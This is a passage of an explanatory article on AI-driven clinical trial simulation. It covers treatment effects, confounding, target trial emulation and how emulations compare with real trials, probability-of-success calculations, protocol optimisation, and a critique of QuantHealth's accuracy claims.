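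The biology in the graph may also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers have studied some proteins for decades and others hardly at all, and a target that no drug has reached before is more likely to be one of the little-studied ones. The formula will produce a vector for the drug even if its few neighbours are uninformative, and the resulting disease scores will look as precise as those for a drug with a thousand good connections. A developer could test how much this matters by removing every drug that acts on a given target from the training data and then predicting their effects. Removing only one would be a much easier test, because the model could still learn from the other drugs that act on the same target.

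A sponsor can reduce the uncertainty by waiting until a drug has been through Phase 1, when its developers know how long it stays in the blood, which doses people tolerate and which side effects appear early. Inbar says QuantHealth also simulates drugs that have not yet reached Phase 1, and for these someone has to enter assumptions about all three into the model.

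## Estimating a drug's effect and turning it into a trial result

A model trained on patient records can forecast how people will fare after they start a drug, but a trial measures how much of that outcome the drug caused. The two can differ so much that a model with accurate forecasts is still wrong about whether a drug helps or harms.

### What a treatment effect is

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains the difference with two heart transplant patients, Zeus and Hera. Zeus dies within five days of receiving a new heart but would have survived without it, so the transplant changed his outcome. Hera survives after her transplant but would have survived anyway, so it had no effect on her outcome.

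Each patient therefore has two potential outcomes, Y¹ with the treatment and Y⁰ without it. The effect on that patient is Y¹ − Y⁰. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1 for Zeus and 0 − 0 = 0 for Hera. Doctors see only one of the two outcomes, because nobody can both have and not have the same operation. A larger database doesn't help, since it also holds only one outcome per patient.

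The average effect in a group is easier to estimate than the effect on one person. It is the average of Y¹ minus the average of Y⁰, and a randomised trial can estimate it because random assignment makes the two arms alike. But an average can hide large differences between individuals. In the textbook's example of a family of 20, a transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten if nobody did, so the average effect is zero.

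QuantHealth advertises predictions of how any patient will respond to any therapy. The company can check its forecast for the treatment a patient received, but no one can directly check how much difference the treatment made to that patient. A simulation can still be useful without getting individual effects right, because a trial's result depends on averages.

### How sicker patients distort a comparison

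Confounding occurs when something that influences the choice of treatment also influences the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half mildly and half severely. A drug lowers the risk of dying within a year from 10% to 5% in mild disease, and from 50% to 40% in severe disease. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with severe disease.

| | On the drug | Deaths | Not on the drug | Deaths |
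|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe disease | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet 33% of the people who took it died, compared with 18% of those who didn't. A model with no data on severity would learn these two figures, which are correct forecasts for the kinds of people who did and didn't get the drug. But subtracting one from the other makes the drug appear to add 15 percentage points to the risk of death.

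The drug's true effect is easy to calculate with data on severity. If all 1,000 patients took the drug, 225 would die (5% of the 500 mild cases and 40% of the 500 severe cases). If nobody took it, 300 would die. The drug therefore lowers the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points.

Real data show distortions of this size in both directions. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) used insurance claims to estimate drug effects that randomised trials had also measured. Its results are mostly hazard ratios, which compare how fast events such as deaths or heart attacks occur in two groups. A ratio of 0.80 means the rate is 20% lower with the drug, and a ratio above 1 means it is higher.

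In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug's effect on cardiovascular events, the hazard ratio was 0.87. In the unadjusted claims data it was 0.57, a benefit about three times as large, probably because healthier or better-off patients were more likely to get the newer drug. Adjustment raised the ratio to 0.82. For an osteoporosis drug tested in a trial called HORIZON, confounding had the opposite effect. The ratio was 0.59 in the trial but 1.08 in the unadjusted claims data, which would suggest slight harm. Adjustment lowered it only to 0.72.

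Researchers can adjust only for what the records contain. Claims often omit the severity of a disease, just as the invented man's claims omitted his blood sugar values.

### Emulating a trial with patient records

Target trial emulation is the most systematic way to estimate an effect from such records. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then analyse the records as if they came from that trial. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and the mistakes it prevents. For the invented man, the target trial might compare semaglutide with another diabetes drug and count hospital admissions within a year.

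**Eligibility.** The trial could admit people with type 2 diabetes who take metformin and have never used either study drug. The man qualifies in July 2021. Existing users are excluded because people who had an early bad reaction have already stopped or died, so those still taking a drug tend to be the ones it suits. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy. An observational study found less heart disease among women already taking it than among women who weren't. A later randomised trial found more heart disease in women assigned to start the therapy. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't, they also found an increased risk.

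Follow-up has to begin at **time zero**, the moment when a patient meets the entry rules and starts a treatment, which for the man is July 2021. If researchers counted from his diabetes diagnosis in November 2020 instead, they would credit semaglutide with the eight months he had to survive before receiving it. Epidemiologists call those months immortal time. In one study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a design with this flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which looked like a large benefit. A proper emulation on the same question gave 1.12, which was compatible with the trial. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

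Nobody randomised these patients, so the researchers group them by the drug they started at time zero, without using anything recorded later. Choosing a suitable comparison drug can remove some confounding in advance. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* describes a study of advanced kidney disease that compared two classes of blood pressure drug. All the patients needed treatment, so the two groups were probably more alike than treated and untreated patients would have been.

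Sometimes the treatments look identical at time zero. If a study compares surgery within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis with no surgery, every patient fits both plans on the day of diagnosis. Sorting patients by what happened later would put everyone who died while waiting into the group without surgery. Researchers can instead place a copy of each patient in both groups, stop following a copy once it departs from its group's plan, and give extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble those dropped.

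To adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients, researchers estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics would get the drug. They can then match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, or weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. In the table above, mild cases had a 20% chance of getting the drug and severe cases an 80% chance, so a treated mild case counts 5 times and a treated severe case 1.25 times. Weighting the 5 deaths among treated mild cases and the 160 among treated severe cases gives 5 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 225 deaths out of 1,000, the correct answer.

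**Outcome.** The researchers count the same event over the same period in both groups. They would count the man's admission in April 2022, nine months after time zero, as an event in the semaglutide group.

### How closely emulations match real trials

The US Food and Drug Administration funded the best-known test, RCT-DUPLICATE, which Wang and Schneeweiss led. The team emulated 32 trials with three American claims databases, matching patients on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each protocol before they compared outcomes between treatments. They chose trials that claims data could plausibly reproduce, so the results reflect favourable conditions for the method.

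The correlation between the emulated and the real effects was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. In 66% of cases, the emulated effect fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the trial's data. Even if two trials of the same size measured the same true effect, the second estimate would fall inside the first trial's interval only about 83% of the time.

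For the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely, 88% of estimates fell inside the interval and the correlation was 0.93. For the other 16, which were harder to copy, the figures were 50% and 0.53. One difficulty is that claims don't record drugs given in hospital, so an emulation of a trial that started a drug after a heart attack has to begin at discharge and misses any earlier benefit. Another is that some benefits take years to appear, and ordinary patients often stop taking a drug long before then.

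Several lung trials required patients to stop their usual inhalers on entry, which can cause flare-ups. In one of them, IMPACT, the ratio was 0.85 in the trial and 1.13 in the emulation, so the estimated effects were in opposite directions. Wang and Schneeweiss reasonably say that such an emulation may address a different question from the trial. But a sponsor wants to know the trial's result, and a simulation based on ordinary care will miss the effects of the trial's own procedures unless somebody adds them.

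The team defined a "close" emulation after seeing the results, which probably makes the comparison look better than it should. *Design differences explain variation in results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) found that three features explained nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier medication at randomisation, and delayed effects. This finding came from trying 1,024 combinations of features on only 29 trials, so it might not hold elsewhere.

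A broader review by a separate team suggests that this holds only in part. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of RCT-DUPLICATE. Close emulations again did better, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.58 overall. But the best combination of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

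On average, the emulated ratios in the review were 0.97 times the trials' ratios, but individual misses were larger. The reviewers counted a pair as concordant if the emulated ratio was between 0.70 and 1.43 times the trial's, and 83% of pairs met that standard. The standard is loose for a sponsor, because with a true hazard ratio of 0.80, an emulation could give anything from 0.56 to 1.14 and still pass. Emulations from claims data alone gave ratios about 11% lower than the trials did, which makes a drug look better than it is when the outcome is something the drug should prevent.

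Nearly all of these researchers knew the trial's result before they began. RCT-DUPLICATE includes two exceptions, for which the team finished the emulation before the trial reported. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, the emulation gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer trial, the emulation gave 1.35 and the trial 1.28. Both predictions were good, but the PRONOUNCE trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so very different estimates would also have fallen within it. Wang and colleagues also cite an older review of 16 observational estimates published before the corresponding trials, which tended to exaggerate the benefit markedly. Those studies didn't use target trial emulation, so the review gives only a reason for caution about emulated results.

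### Cancer trials

Claims data are a poor source for emulating cancer trials because they lack details such as how far the disease has spread. In *TRIALSCOPE* (2023), González, Ueno and colleagues at Microsoft and the American health system Providence used language models to extract such details from doctors' notes, then emulated 11 lung cancer trials. Nine of those trials had published hazard ratios for survival.

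González and colleagues report that all nine simulations were statistically equivalent to the trials, but that test is easy to pass with small groups. The simulation of the OAK trial had only 41 patients on the new drug, and its interval ran from 0.38 to 1.06. Eight of the nine trials showed a clear survival benefit, meaning that the whole interval was below 1, but only five of the simulations of those eight trials did. In the worst case, KEYNOTE-024, the ratio was 0.63 in the trial and 0.90 in the simulation.

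The team also simulated EMPHASIS, a trial that stopped because it couldn't recruit enough patients, and estimated a ratio of 0.76. With no trial result for comparison, they relied on five diagnostic checks. One was to reassign patients to the two groups at random and confirm that the apparent benefit vanished. But it would vanish even if it came entirely from an unrecorded difference between the groups, because random reassignment removes that difference too. Schneider (2025), in *TRIALSCOPE: Using AI to scale real-world data*, reports that Issa Dahabreh and colleagues made a similar objection in an editorial, saying the checks didn't deal adequately with unmeasured confounding. In another editorial, David Ouyang and Jeffrey Drazen doubted that the method would work as well for conditions such as asthma or headache, where diagnosis and outcomes are more subjective.

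Orcutt, Chen and colleagues had less success with TrialTranslator, a system they describe in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025). They emulated 11 trials in four cancers, using records that the company Flatiron Health had collected from about 280 American clinics. The new treatment did significantly better in nine emulations, but the benefit was on average 35% smaller than in the trials, and the gap in median survival between the arms was 3.0 months shorter.

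KEYNOTE-024 was again among the poor matches. In the trial, the drug added 4.3 months to the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died. Orcutt and colleagues divided patients into three groups by risk of death and found a gain of under a month in each. Two separate sets of records gave a much weaker result than the trial, which suggests the cause isn't a fault in one database. Ordinary patients are often frailer than trial participants, and many in the comparison groups later switched to the new drug. Both could have contributed to the difference, as could confounding.

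Orcutt and colleagues included only trials in which the treatment had worked. Anyone who predicted a benefit every time would have been right in all 11 trials, so nine out of 11 is no evidence that the method can identify drugs that will fail.

| Comparison | Records | Trials compared | Estimates inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss | US insurance claims | 32 | 66% (88% for close emulations) |
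| Wang and colleagues | Mixed, about half claims | 106 pairs | 69% (79% for close emulations) |
| González and colleagues | One US health system | 9 in lung cancer | 8 of 9 |
| Orcutt and colleagues | About 280 US cancer clinics | 11 in four cancers | 5 of 11 |

### When no doctor has prescribed the drug

All of these methods need patients who took the drug. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, which means that every kind of patient in the analysis must have some chance of getting each treatment. Weighting divides by that chance, so a treated patient who had a 20% chance of getting the drug counts 5 times, and one who had a 1% chance counts 100 times. If nobody has ever prescribed the drug, the chance is zero, so there are no treated patients to weight and the formula would divide by zero.

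More records of other treatments don't solve this. Orcutt and colleagues tested their method on partly artificial data with a known true effect. The bias was typically under 4% when positivity held and the data included every confounder. It grew when either condition failed, and larger samples then made the confidence intervals less reliable, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

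Forecasts for the control arm don't have this problem, and Flatiron Health has tested their accuracy. Griffith, Manfredonia and colleagues (2026), in *From Real-World Data (RWD) to Digital Twins*, trained four kinds of model on data from 12,088 patients who started chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer between 2011 and 2016. For 3,964 other patients from the same records, predicted survival curves differed from the real ones by an average of 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Cohen, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twin models for counterfactual prediction in NSCLC*, then compared predictions with results from two real trials, IMpower131 and IMpower132, and found average differences below 5%.

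That is a good result for patients outside the training data, but it concerns survival on chemotherapy, the trials' control treatment, and doesn't test whether a model can predict the effect of a new treatment. Even an error of 4 points could matter. If a drug raises one-year survival from 45% to 53%, a control forecast that is 4 points too high would halve the apparent benefit, unless the forecast for the treated arm had the same error.

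For the treated arm, using a knowledge graph to borrow from related drugs adds a second source of error. The developer must estimate the older drugs' effects from records that may be confounded, and then assume that the new drug will have similar effects. Training on the results of randomised trials would avoid the confounding but leave far fewer examples to learn from.

Even for marketed drugs, the size of an effect can be harder to predict than the ranking of treatments. *Emulating real-world GLP-1 efficacy in type 2 diabetes* describes a simulation of LEAD-5, a three-arm diabetes trial, with virtual patients. The simulation reproduced the order of the three treatments, but it overestimated some effects and showed a difference in blood pressure that the trial did not. A ranking might be enough to choose among drugs, but a trial's chance of success depends heavily on the size of the effect.

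### From an effect to a chance of success

Suppose that a drug improves a symptom score by 3 points more than a placebo does, and that patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standardised effect, written δ, is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. For a trial with two equal arms, the number of patients needed in each is approximately:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here α is the significance level, usually 5%, and 1 − β is the power, the chance that the trial succeeds if the true effect is δ. The *z* values come from the bell curve: 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power. The formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175 patients per arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, a drug half as effective needs four times as many patients, about 700 per arm.

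The trial's power is 80% only if the true effect is 0.3. For any other true effect δ, the power of the same trial is Φ(δ√(n/2) − 1.96), where Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve below *x*.

| True standardised effect | Chance of success with 175 patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.45 | 99% |

Before the trial, nobody knows which row applies. The probability of success is the average of these chances over all plausible effects, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that the sponsor's best estimate is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The trial succeeds if the effect it measures is more than 1.96 × √(2/175) = 0.210. The measured effect varies because the true effect is uncertain and because patients differ by chance, so its standard deviation is √(0.15² + 2/175) = 0.184. This gives:

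$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.300 - 0.210}{0.184}\right) = \Phi(0.49) \approx 69\%$$

The uncertainty about the drug's effect is symmetrical, but it lowers the chance of success. If the effect is 0.15 instead of the expected 0.3, the chance falls by 51 points, whereas an effect of 0.45 raises it by only 19 points because it can't go above 100%. Doubling the trial to 350 patients per arm would raise the power at an effect of 0.3 to 98%, but the probability of success to only 82%.

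The standard deviation of 0.15 affects the answer as much as the best estimate does, and a developer could easily choose one that is too small. The same method's past errors are a sensible starting point. In RCT-DUPLICATE, about 95% of the differences between trial and emulation fell within a range that, for an emulated hazard ratio of 0.80, corresponds to trial results from 0.55 to 1.18. Some of that spread is due to chance in the trials, but a developer extrapolating to a drug that has not yet been prescribed should normally allow for more error.

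Bias in the estimate is worse than uncertainty around it, because bias doesn't show up in the calculation. If a simulation estimates the effect at 0.3 and the true effect is 0.2, the trial with 175 patients per arm has a 46% chance of success.

Software that simulates individual patients can estimate the probability of success by running many simulated trials. For each one, it draws a plausible true effect, picks 350 simulated patients, assigns them to two arms at random, generates an outcome for each patient and runs the planned statistical test. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of significant results is the estimate. In the simple case above, it would agree with the formula, but the method can also handle complications such as patients who drop out or a benefit that appears late. Each simulated trial has to be the same size as the planned one, because with a million simulated patients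 even a trivial effect would be significant. More repetitions calculate more precisely what the assumptions imply, but they don't add evidence about the drug.

### Simulating a trial from drug concentrations

Drug companies simulated trials long before they had models trained on millions of records. The older approach uses equations for what the body does to a drug and what the drug does to the body. In the simplest version, the concentration in the blood *t* hours after an injection is:

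$$C(t) = \frac{\text{dose}}{V}\, e^{-(CL/V)\,t}$$

*V* is the volume through which the drug spreads, and *CL* is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. With a dose of 100 mg, a volume of 50 litres and a clearance of 5 litres an hour, the concentration starts at 2 mg per litre and falls to 0.74 after ten hours. Another equation converts concentration into a response, such as a change in a blood marker. Modellers vary the clearance and other values between simulated patients because real patients differ.

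In *Integrating PKPD and disease progression machine learning models*, Stathopoulos, Pasculli and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with machine learning for a prostate cancer drug. They modelled the drug's concentration using Phase 1 and 2 data, then its effect on PSA, a blood marker of the disease, using Phase 2 data. A machine learning model trained on other prostate cancer patients forecast each simulated patient's survival from their PSA and other characteristics. The team could then vary the dose and the entry rules to see how the expected chance of success in Phase 3 changed.

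| Approach | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Target trial emulation | Records of people who took the drug and of comparable people who took something else |
| Prediction from related drugs | Patient outcomes on those drugs, and a description of the new one |
| Concentration and response equations | Early trial data on the new drug, and a known link from the marker to the trial's endpoint |

The equations handle dose directly, unlike a knowledge graph, and their data come from people who took the new drug. The weak point is the link from the marker to the endpoint. Stathopoulos and colleagues found that marital status was an influential predictor in their survival model. It may well predict survival, but that doesn't mean it affects the tumour. Similarly, if a new drug lowered PSA without slowing the cancer, the model would still forecast longer survival.

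## Comparing trial designs and choosing which patients to enrol

Once software can estimate a protocol's chance of success, a sponsor can change the protocol and run the estimate again. Inbar told Buntz the aim is to decide "who to treat, when to treat, and how to treat". A sponsor has six main choices, and improving one usually has a drawback elsewhere.

| Choice | Possible gain | Possible cost |
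|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Stricter rules can select patients who respond better | Slower recruitment, and results that apply to fewer people |
| Dose | A higher dose may work better | More side effects, and more patients who stop treatment |
| Comparator | A benefit is easier to show against a placebo than against a good existing drug | Doctors and insurers learn less about whether to switch |
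| Endpoint | An early measurement can show a large effect quickly | Regulators may not accept it as proof that patients are better off |
| Duration | Longer follow-up catches slow benefits | More dropouts and a later launch |
| Size | More patients make a real effect easier to detect | Higher costs and longer recruitment |

The choice of endpoint can greatly change how many patients a trial needs. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (Richter, Friede and Rahnenführer, 2021) gives the example of indacaterol, an inhaled drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). At the best of four doses, its standardised effect was about 0.95 on a breathing test after 15 days and about 0.23 on the share of days with poorly controlled symptoms over 26 weeks. By the sample-size formula, a two-arm trial with 80% power would need about 18 patients per arm to detect the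 first effect and 297 to detect the second. But the smaller trial wouldn't show whether the drug reduces how often patients' symptoms are poorly controlled.

A protocol can use both measurements. In one version of the indacaterol design, 500 patients take one of the four doses or a placebo, and the two doses with the best breathing results advance to the second stage. Another 900 patients then take one of those two doses or a placebo, and the 26-week outcome determines whether the trial succeeds.

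### How software searches thousands of protocols

QuantHealth says it ran thousands of simulated trials to choose a protocol in one case study, but it hasn't published how it scores or searches them. Richter and colleagues explain one method in full. The software needs assumptions about the disease and the drug, a list of the design options, and a measure of performance. Each design's score is the share of its simulated trials that succeed.

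Richter and colleagues varied only how to select doses after the first stage and how to divide patients between the stages, but their full grid still contained 1,350 designs, each needing 1,000 simulated trials. A real protocol has many more options. Ten yes-or-no entry criteria define 1,024 patient groups, and combining these with three doses, two comparators and two durations gives 12,288 designs.

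Bayesian optimisation avoids scoring every design. The software scores a few random designs, 16 in this case, and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any other design and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then simulates a design that looks promising or whose score is very uncertain, updates the model and repeats. After 116 designs, this search found protocols about as powerful as the best in the full grid, in roughly 3 hours of computing instead of 56.

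Software that also scores time and cost can discard any design that is no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one. Suppose design A has a 70% chance of success and takes 24 months, B has a 65% chance and takes 18, and C has a 64% chance and takes 20. The software can discard C because B is both faster and more likely to succeed. The sponsor still has to choose between A and B by deciding whether an increase of five percentage points in the chance of success justifies six more months.

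### The case for narrower enrolment

Patients who can't benefit from a drug dilute its measured effect. Suppose the standardised effect is 0.3 in patients who can respond, but 30% of patients can't. The average effect falls to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the number of patients needed for 80% power rises from about 175 to 356 per arm. With a perfect test for who can respond, the sponsor could screen 500 people and enrol 350 of them, instead of enrolling 712.

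Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test turns away 80% of the people who can't respond to the drug, but also 20% of those who can. Out of 100 candidates, 62 get in, and 56 of them can respond, so the average effect is 0.27. The trial needs about 214 patients per arm, and the sponsor has to screen about 690 people to fill both arms. The trial is still much smaller than the unselected one. But a fifth of the people the drug could help can't join, and they may not get it later if regulators approve it only for people who pass the test.

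In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of selection on data from AMARANTH, a trial of the Alzheimer's drug lanabecestat. The trial had stopped early because the drug didn't appear to slow cognitive decline. The researchers used a model trained on other patients to predict, from initial brain scans and a genetic test, who would decline slowly and who rapidly. Among the slow decliners, patients on the higher dose worsened 46% less on a dementia rating scale than patients on placebo, a standardised effect of 0.51. Across both groups the effect was 0.15. They calculated that a new trial with 90% power would need 82 slow decliners per arm, compared with 762 unselected patients.

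This calculation assumes that 0.51 is exact. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.92, so the new trial might need anywhere from 25 to about 2,000 patients per arm. The model had not trained on AMARANTH data, which strengthens the result, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had failed. In slow decliners, the lower dose showed no significant benefit, and the higher dose showed no significant benefit on a second scale, which the paper's methods section lists as the trial's primary outcome.

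Screening is a large expense in Alzheimer's trials. Welchman and Kourtzi (2025), in *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI*, found that 72.9% of candidates in several major trials failed screening. They estimate that a sponsor can spend more on the people it rejects than on those who stay in the trial for two years. Only about a third of AMARANTH's patients were slow decliners, so enrolling only slow decliners would raise the rejection rate to about 91%. But finding 164 of them would still take only about 1,800 screenings, compared with about 5,600 to find the 1,524 patients for an unselected trial, so the narrow trial would be much cheaper if the effect of 0.51 is real.

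Welchman and Kourtzi also ask whether doctors would need the selection software to prescribe a drug that succeeded this way. If so, patients might need the same costly scans. They discuss an alternative called adaptive enrichment, in which the sponsor enrols both groups and stops recruiting one if a planned interim analysis shows that it isn't benefiting. The trial starts out larger, but the sponsor doesn't have to trust the model's choice of patients before seeing any results.

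### When broader enrolment does no harm

Some entry rules exclude people without making the drug's effect clearer. Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) describes Trial Pathfinder, a program that researchers at Stanford and Genentech built to find such rules. They used the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer to emulate completed trials under different entry rules and compared the hazard ratios for survival.

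*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, a review, reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original eligibility criteria. Dropping the criteria that made little difference doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly more effective. The team also examined 22 cancer trials with more than 11,500 patients and found that strict criteria did little to reduce withdrawals due to side effects. James Zou, who co-led the work, said that sponsors had sometimes just copied criteria from earlier studies.

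Trial Pathfinder rates each eligibility criterion by its Shapley value, the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion to the possible combinations of the others. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.78 with a kidney-function rule, 0.82 with an age limit and 0.79 with both. The kidney rule lowers the ratio by 0.02 on its own and by 0.03 when added to the age limit, so its Shapley value is −0.025. The age limit's value is +0.015, so the program would keep the kidney rule and drop the age limit.

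These results are a good reason to question inherited criteria, but they don't show that everyone excluded from a trial would do equally well in it, because doctors had judged the ineligible patients in the records fit for the treatment. Orcutt and colleagues also suggest that doctors tend to recruit patients with a better outlook whatever the criteria say, so changing a written rule may affect who enrols less than one would expect from the records. As with any emulation, a sponsor with a new drug would have to rely on records for a similar one.

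### Two tests from 2026

Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, used a version of Trial Pathfinder at Pfizer to study dupilumab, an antibody drug, in asthma and COPD. Of the criteria they could apply to the patient records, the tool kept 10 of 21 for asthma and 9 of 29 for COPD. The number of eligible patients in the records almost doubled for asthma, to 219,580, and rose from 4,333 to 118,739 for COPD.

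They judged the drug by the ratio of yearly flare-up rates, where a lower number means a larger benefit.

| | Asthma | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Real trial | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Emulation with all available criteria | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Emulation with the selected criteria | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Makgoeng and colleagues write that the estimates changed by less than 10%, but their own figures show larger changes, most clearly for COPD. Dupilumab reduced flare-ups by 23% in the real COPD trial and appears to reduce them by 65% with the selected criteria. The method keeps a criterion if it makes the drug look better, so it will also keep criteria that do so only through chance or confounding.

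The researchers argue that an unrecorded factor would need more than a fourfold association with both treatment and flare-ups to explain the benefit. This threshold, called the E-value, is calculated from the estimated benefit, so an exaggerated estimate makes the result look more secure.

*Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selected patients by their predicted benefit from dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug. In the real trial, the hazard ratio for death was 0.83. The paper's emulation of the trial with Mayo Clinic records had only 149 patients on the drug and gave a ratio of 1.68, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.41. A model then divided the patients into a group that seemed to benefit, with a ratio of 0.20 but only 47 patients on the drug, and a group that seemed to be harmed, with a ratio of 6.68.

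I would be a mistake to plan a trial around either number.

Li and colleagues tested the groups on the same cohort they had used to find them. Sorting patients by apparent benefit can produce one group that seems to benefit and another that seems to be harmed, even if the drug affects everyone equally. The researchers call for validation on other data before anyone bases a trial on these groups.

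### Why the best-scoring design disappoints

Any search that picks the highest of many uncertain scores has this problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate was favourable.

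If 5,000 designs all have a true 40% chance of success, and each design's score has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest score will be inflated by chance. The highest of 5,000 such draws is on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the top design will appear to have about a 58% chance of success (40 + 3.7 × 5 ≈ 58), although it is no better than the rest.

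| Designs compared | Average top score when every true chance is 40% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 58% |

The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then needs less luck to rank first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average overestimate is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and 0.21 if they are 2 apart.

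Designs for narrow patient groups are especially likely to win by luck, because their scores are often based on few patients and so have larger errors. In a real search, many designs also share errors. For example, if the software overestimates the drug's effect, nearly every score will be too high, which adds to the exaggeration from picking the design with the highest score.

### Correcting the winning score

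Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards the average, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In a simple version:

$$\text{adjusted score} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{score} - m)$$

Here *m* is the average score, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and τ is the standard deviation of the designs' true chances of success. In the example above, τ is zero, so every adjusted score is 40%. If τ were 5 points, the same as σ, the top score would be about 66%. The formula would halve the gap between that score and the average, giving an adjusted score of 53%, which is the true chance of success such a design would have on average.

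Shrinkage can also change which design ranks first, because a score with a larger error moves further towards the average. But it depends on estimates of τ and σ, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to such starting assumptions.

Another remedy is to score the finalists again and discard the scores used to select them. Richter and colleagues did this by running 20 new evaluations of each winning design. With 10,000 new simulated trials per finalist, the random error in a 40% chance falls to about half a percentage point. However, rescoring corrects only for chance in the simulation. If the patient records introduced errors into the model, the developer needs to re-estimate the effect in patients whose records were not used in the search, preferably from a different database.

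In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several ways to correct the estimated value of the treatment that performs best in an experiment. When the treatments were similar, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to estimate its value. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate did best. Picking the highest uncorrected estimate was also the best way to choose a treatment. By the same reasoning, a sponsor comparing equally uncertain designs can sensibly choose the one with the highest score, but shouldn't budget as if that score were accurate.

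A sponsor should also check how each shortlisted design performs when the assumptions change. Suppose that design A has a 62% chance of success if the drug works within six months and 26% if it takes a year, while design B has 56% and 48%. A search that simulates only the six-month case will rank A first. If the two cases are equally likely, B is the better choice, because its overall chance of success is 52% and A's is 44%.

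Zhang, Boutmy and colleagues at Merck KGaA and the simulation company InSilicoTrials ran a check of this kind in *From Real-World Data (RWD) to In-Silico Design*. They trained models on records from four medical centres, generated 500 artificial datasets of about 2,000 patients each, and repeated their analysis on every one. The average result differed from the original by 15% of the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The direction of the effect also stayed the same when they varied the mix of patients. But every dataset came from models trained on the same records, so any confounding in those records could have carried over into all of them.

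## Checking the claim of up to 90 per cent accuracy

QuantHealth has advertised an accuracy figure since at least January 2024, when it reported "86 percent accuracy on the binary endpoint metric". This presumably means the share of trials for which it correctly predicted whether the drug would meet the primary endpoint, but the company doesn't seem to have published a full definition.

| Announced | Accuracy | Trials simulated | Breakdown published |
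|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 86% | Not given | None |
| August 2024 | 85% | Over 100 | Accuracy by phase and for four disease areas |
| July 2025 | Up to 90% | Over 350 | Number of Phase 2 and first-in-class trials, without their accuracy |
| May 2026 | Up to 90% | Over 600 | None |

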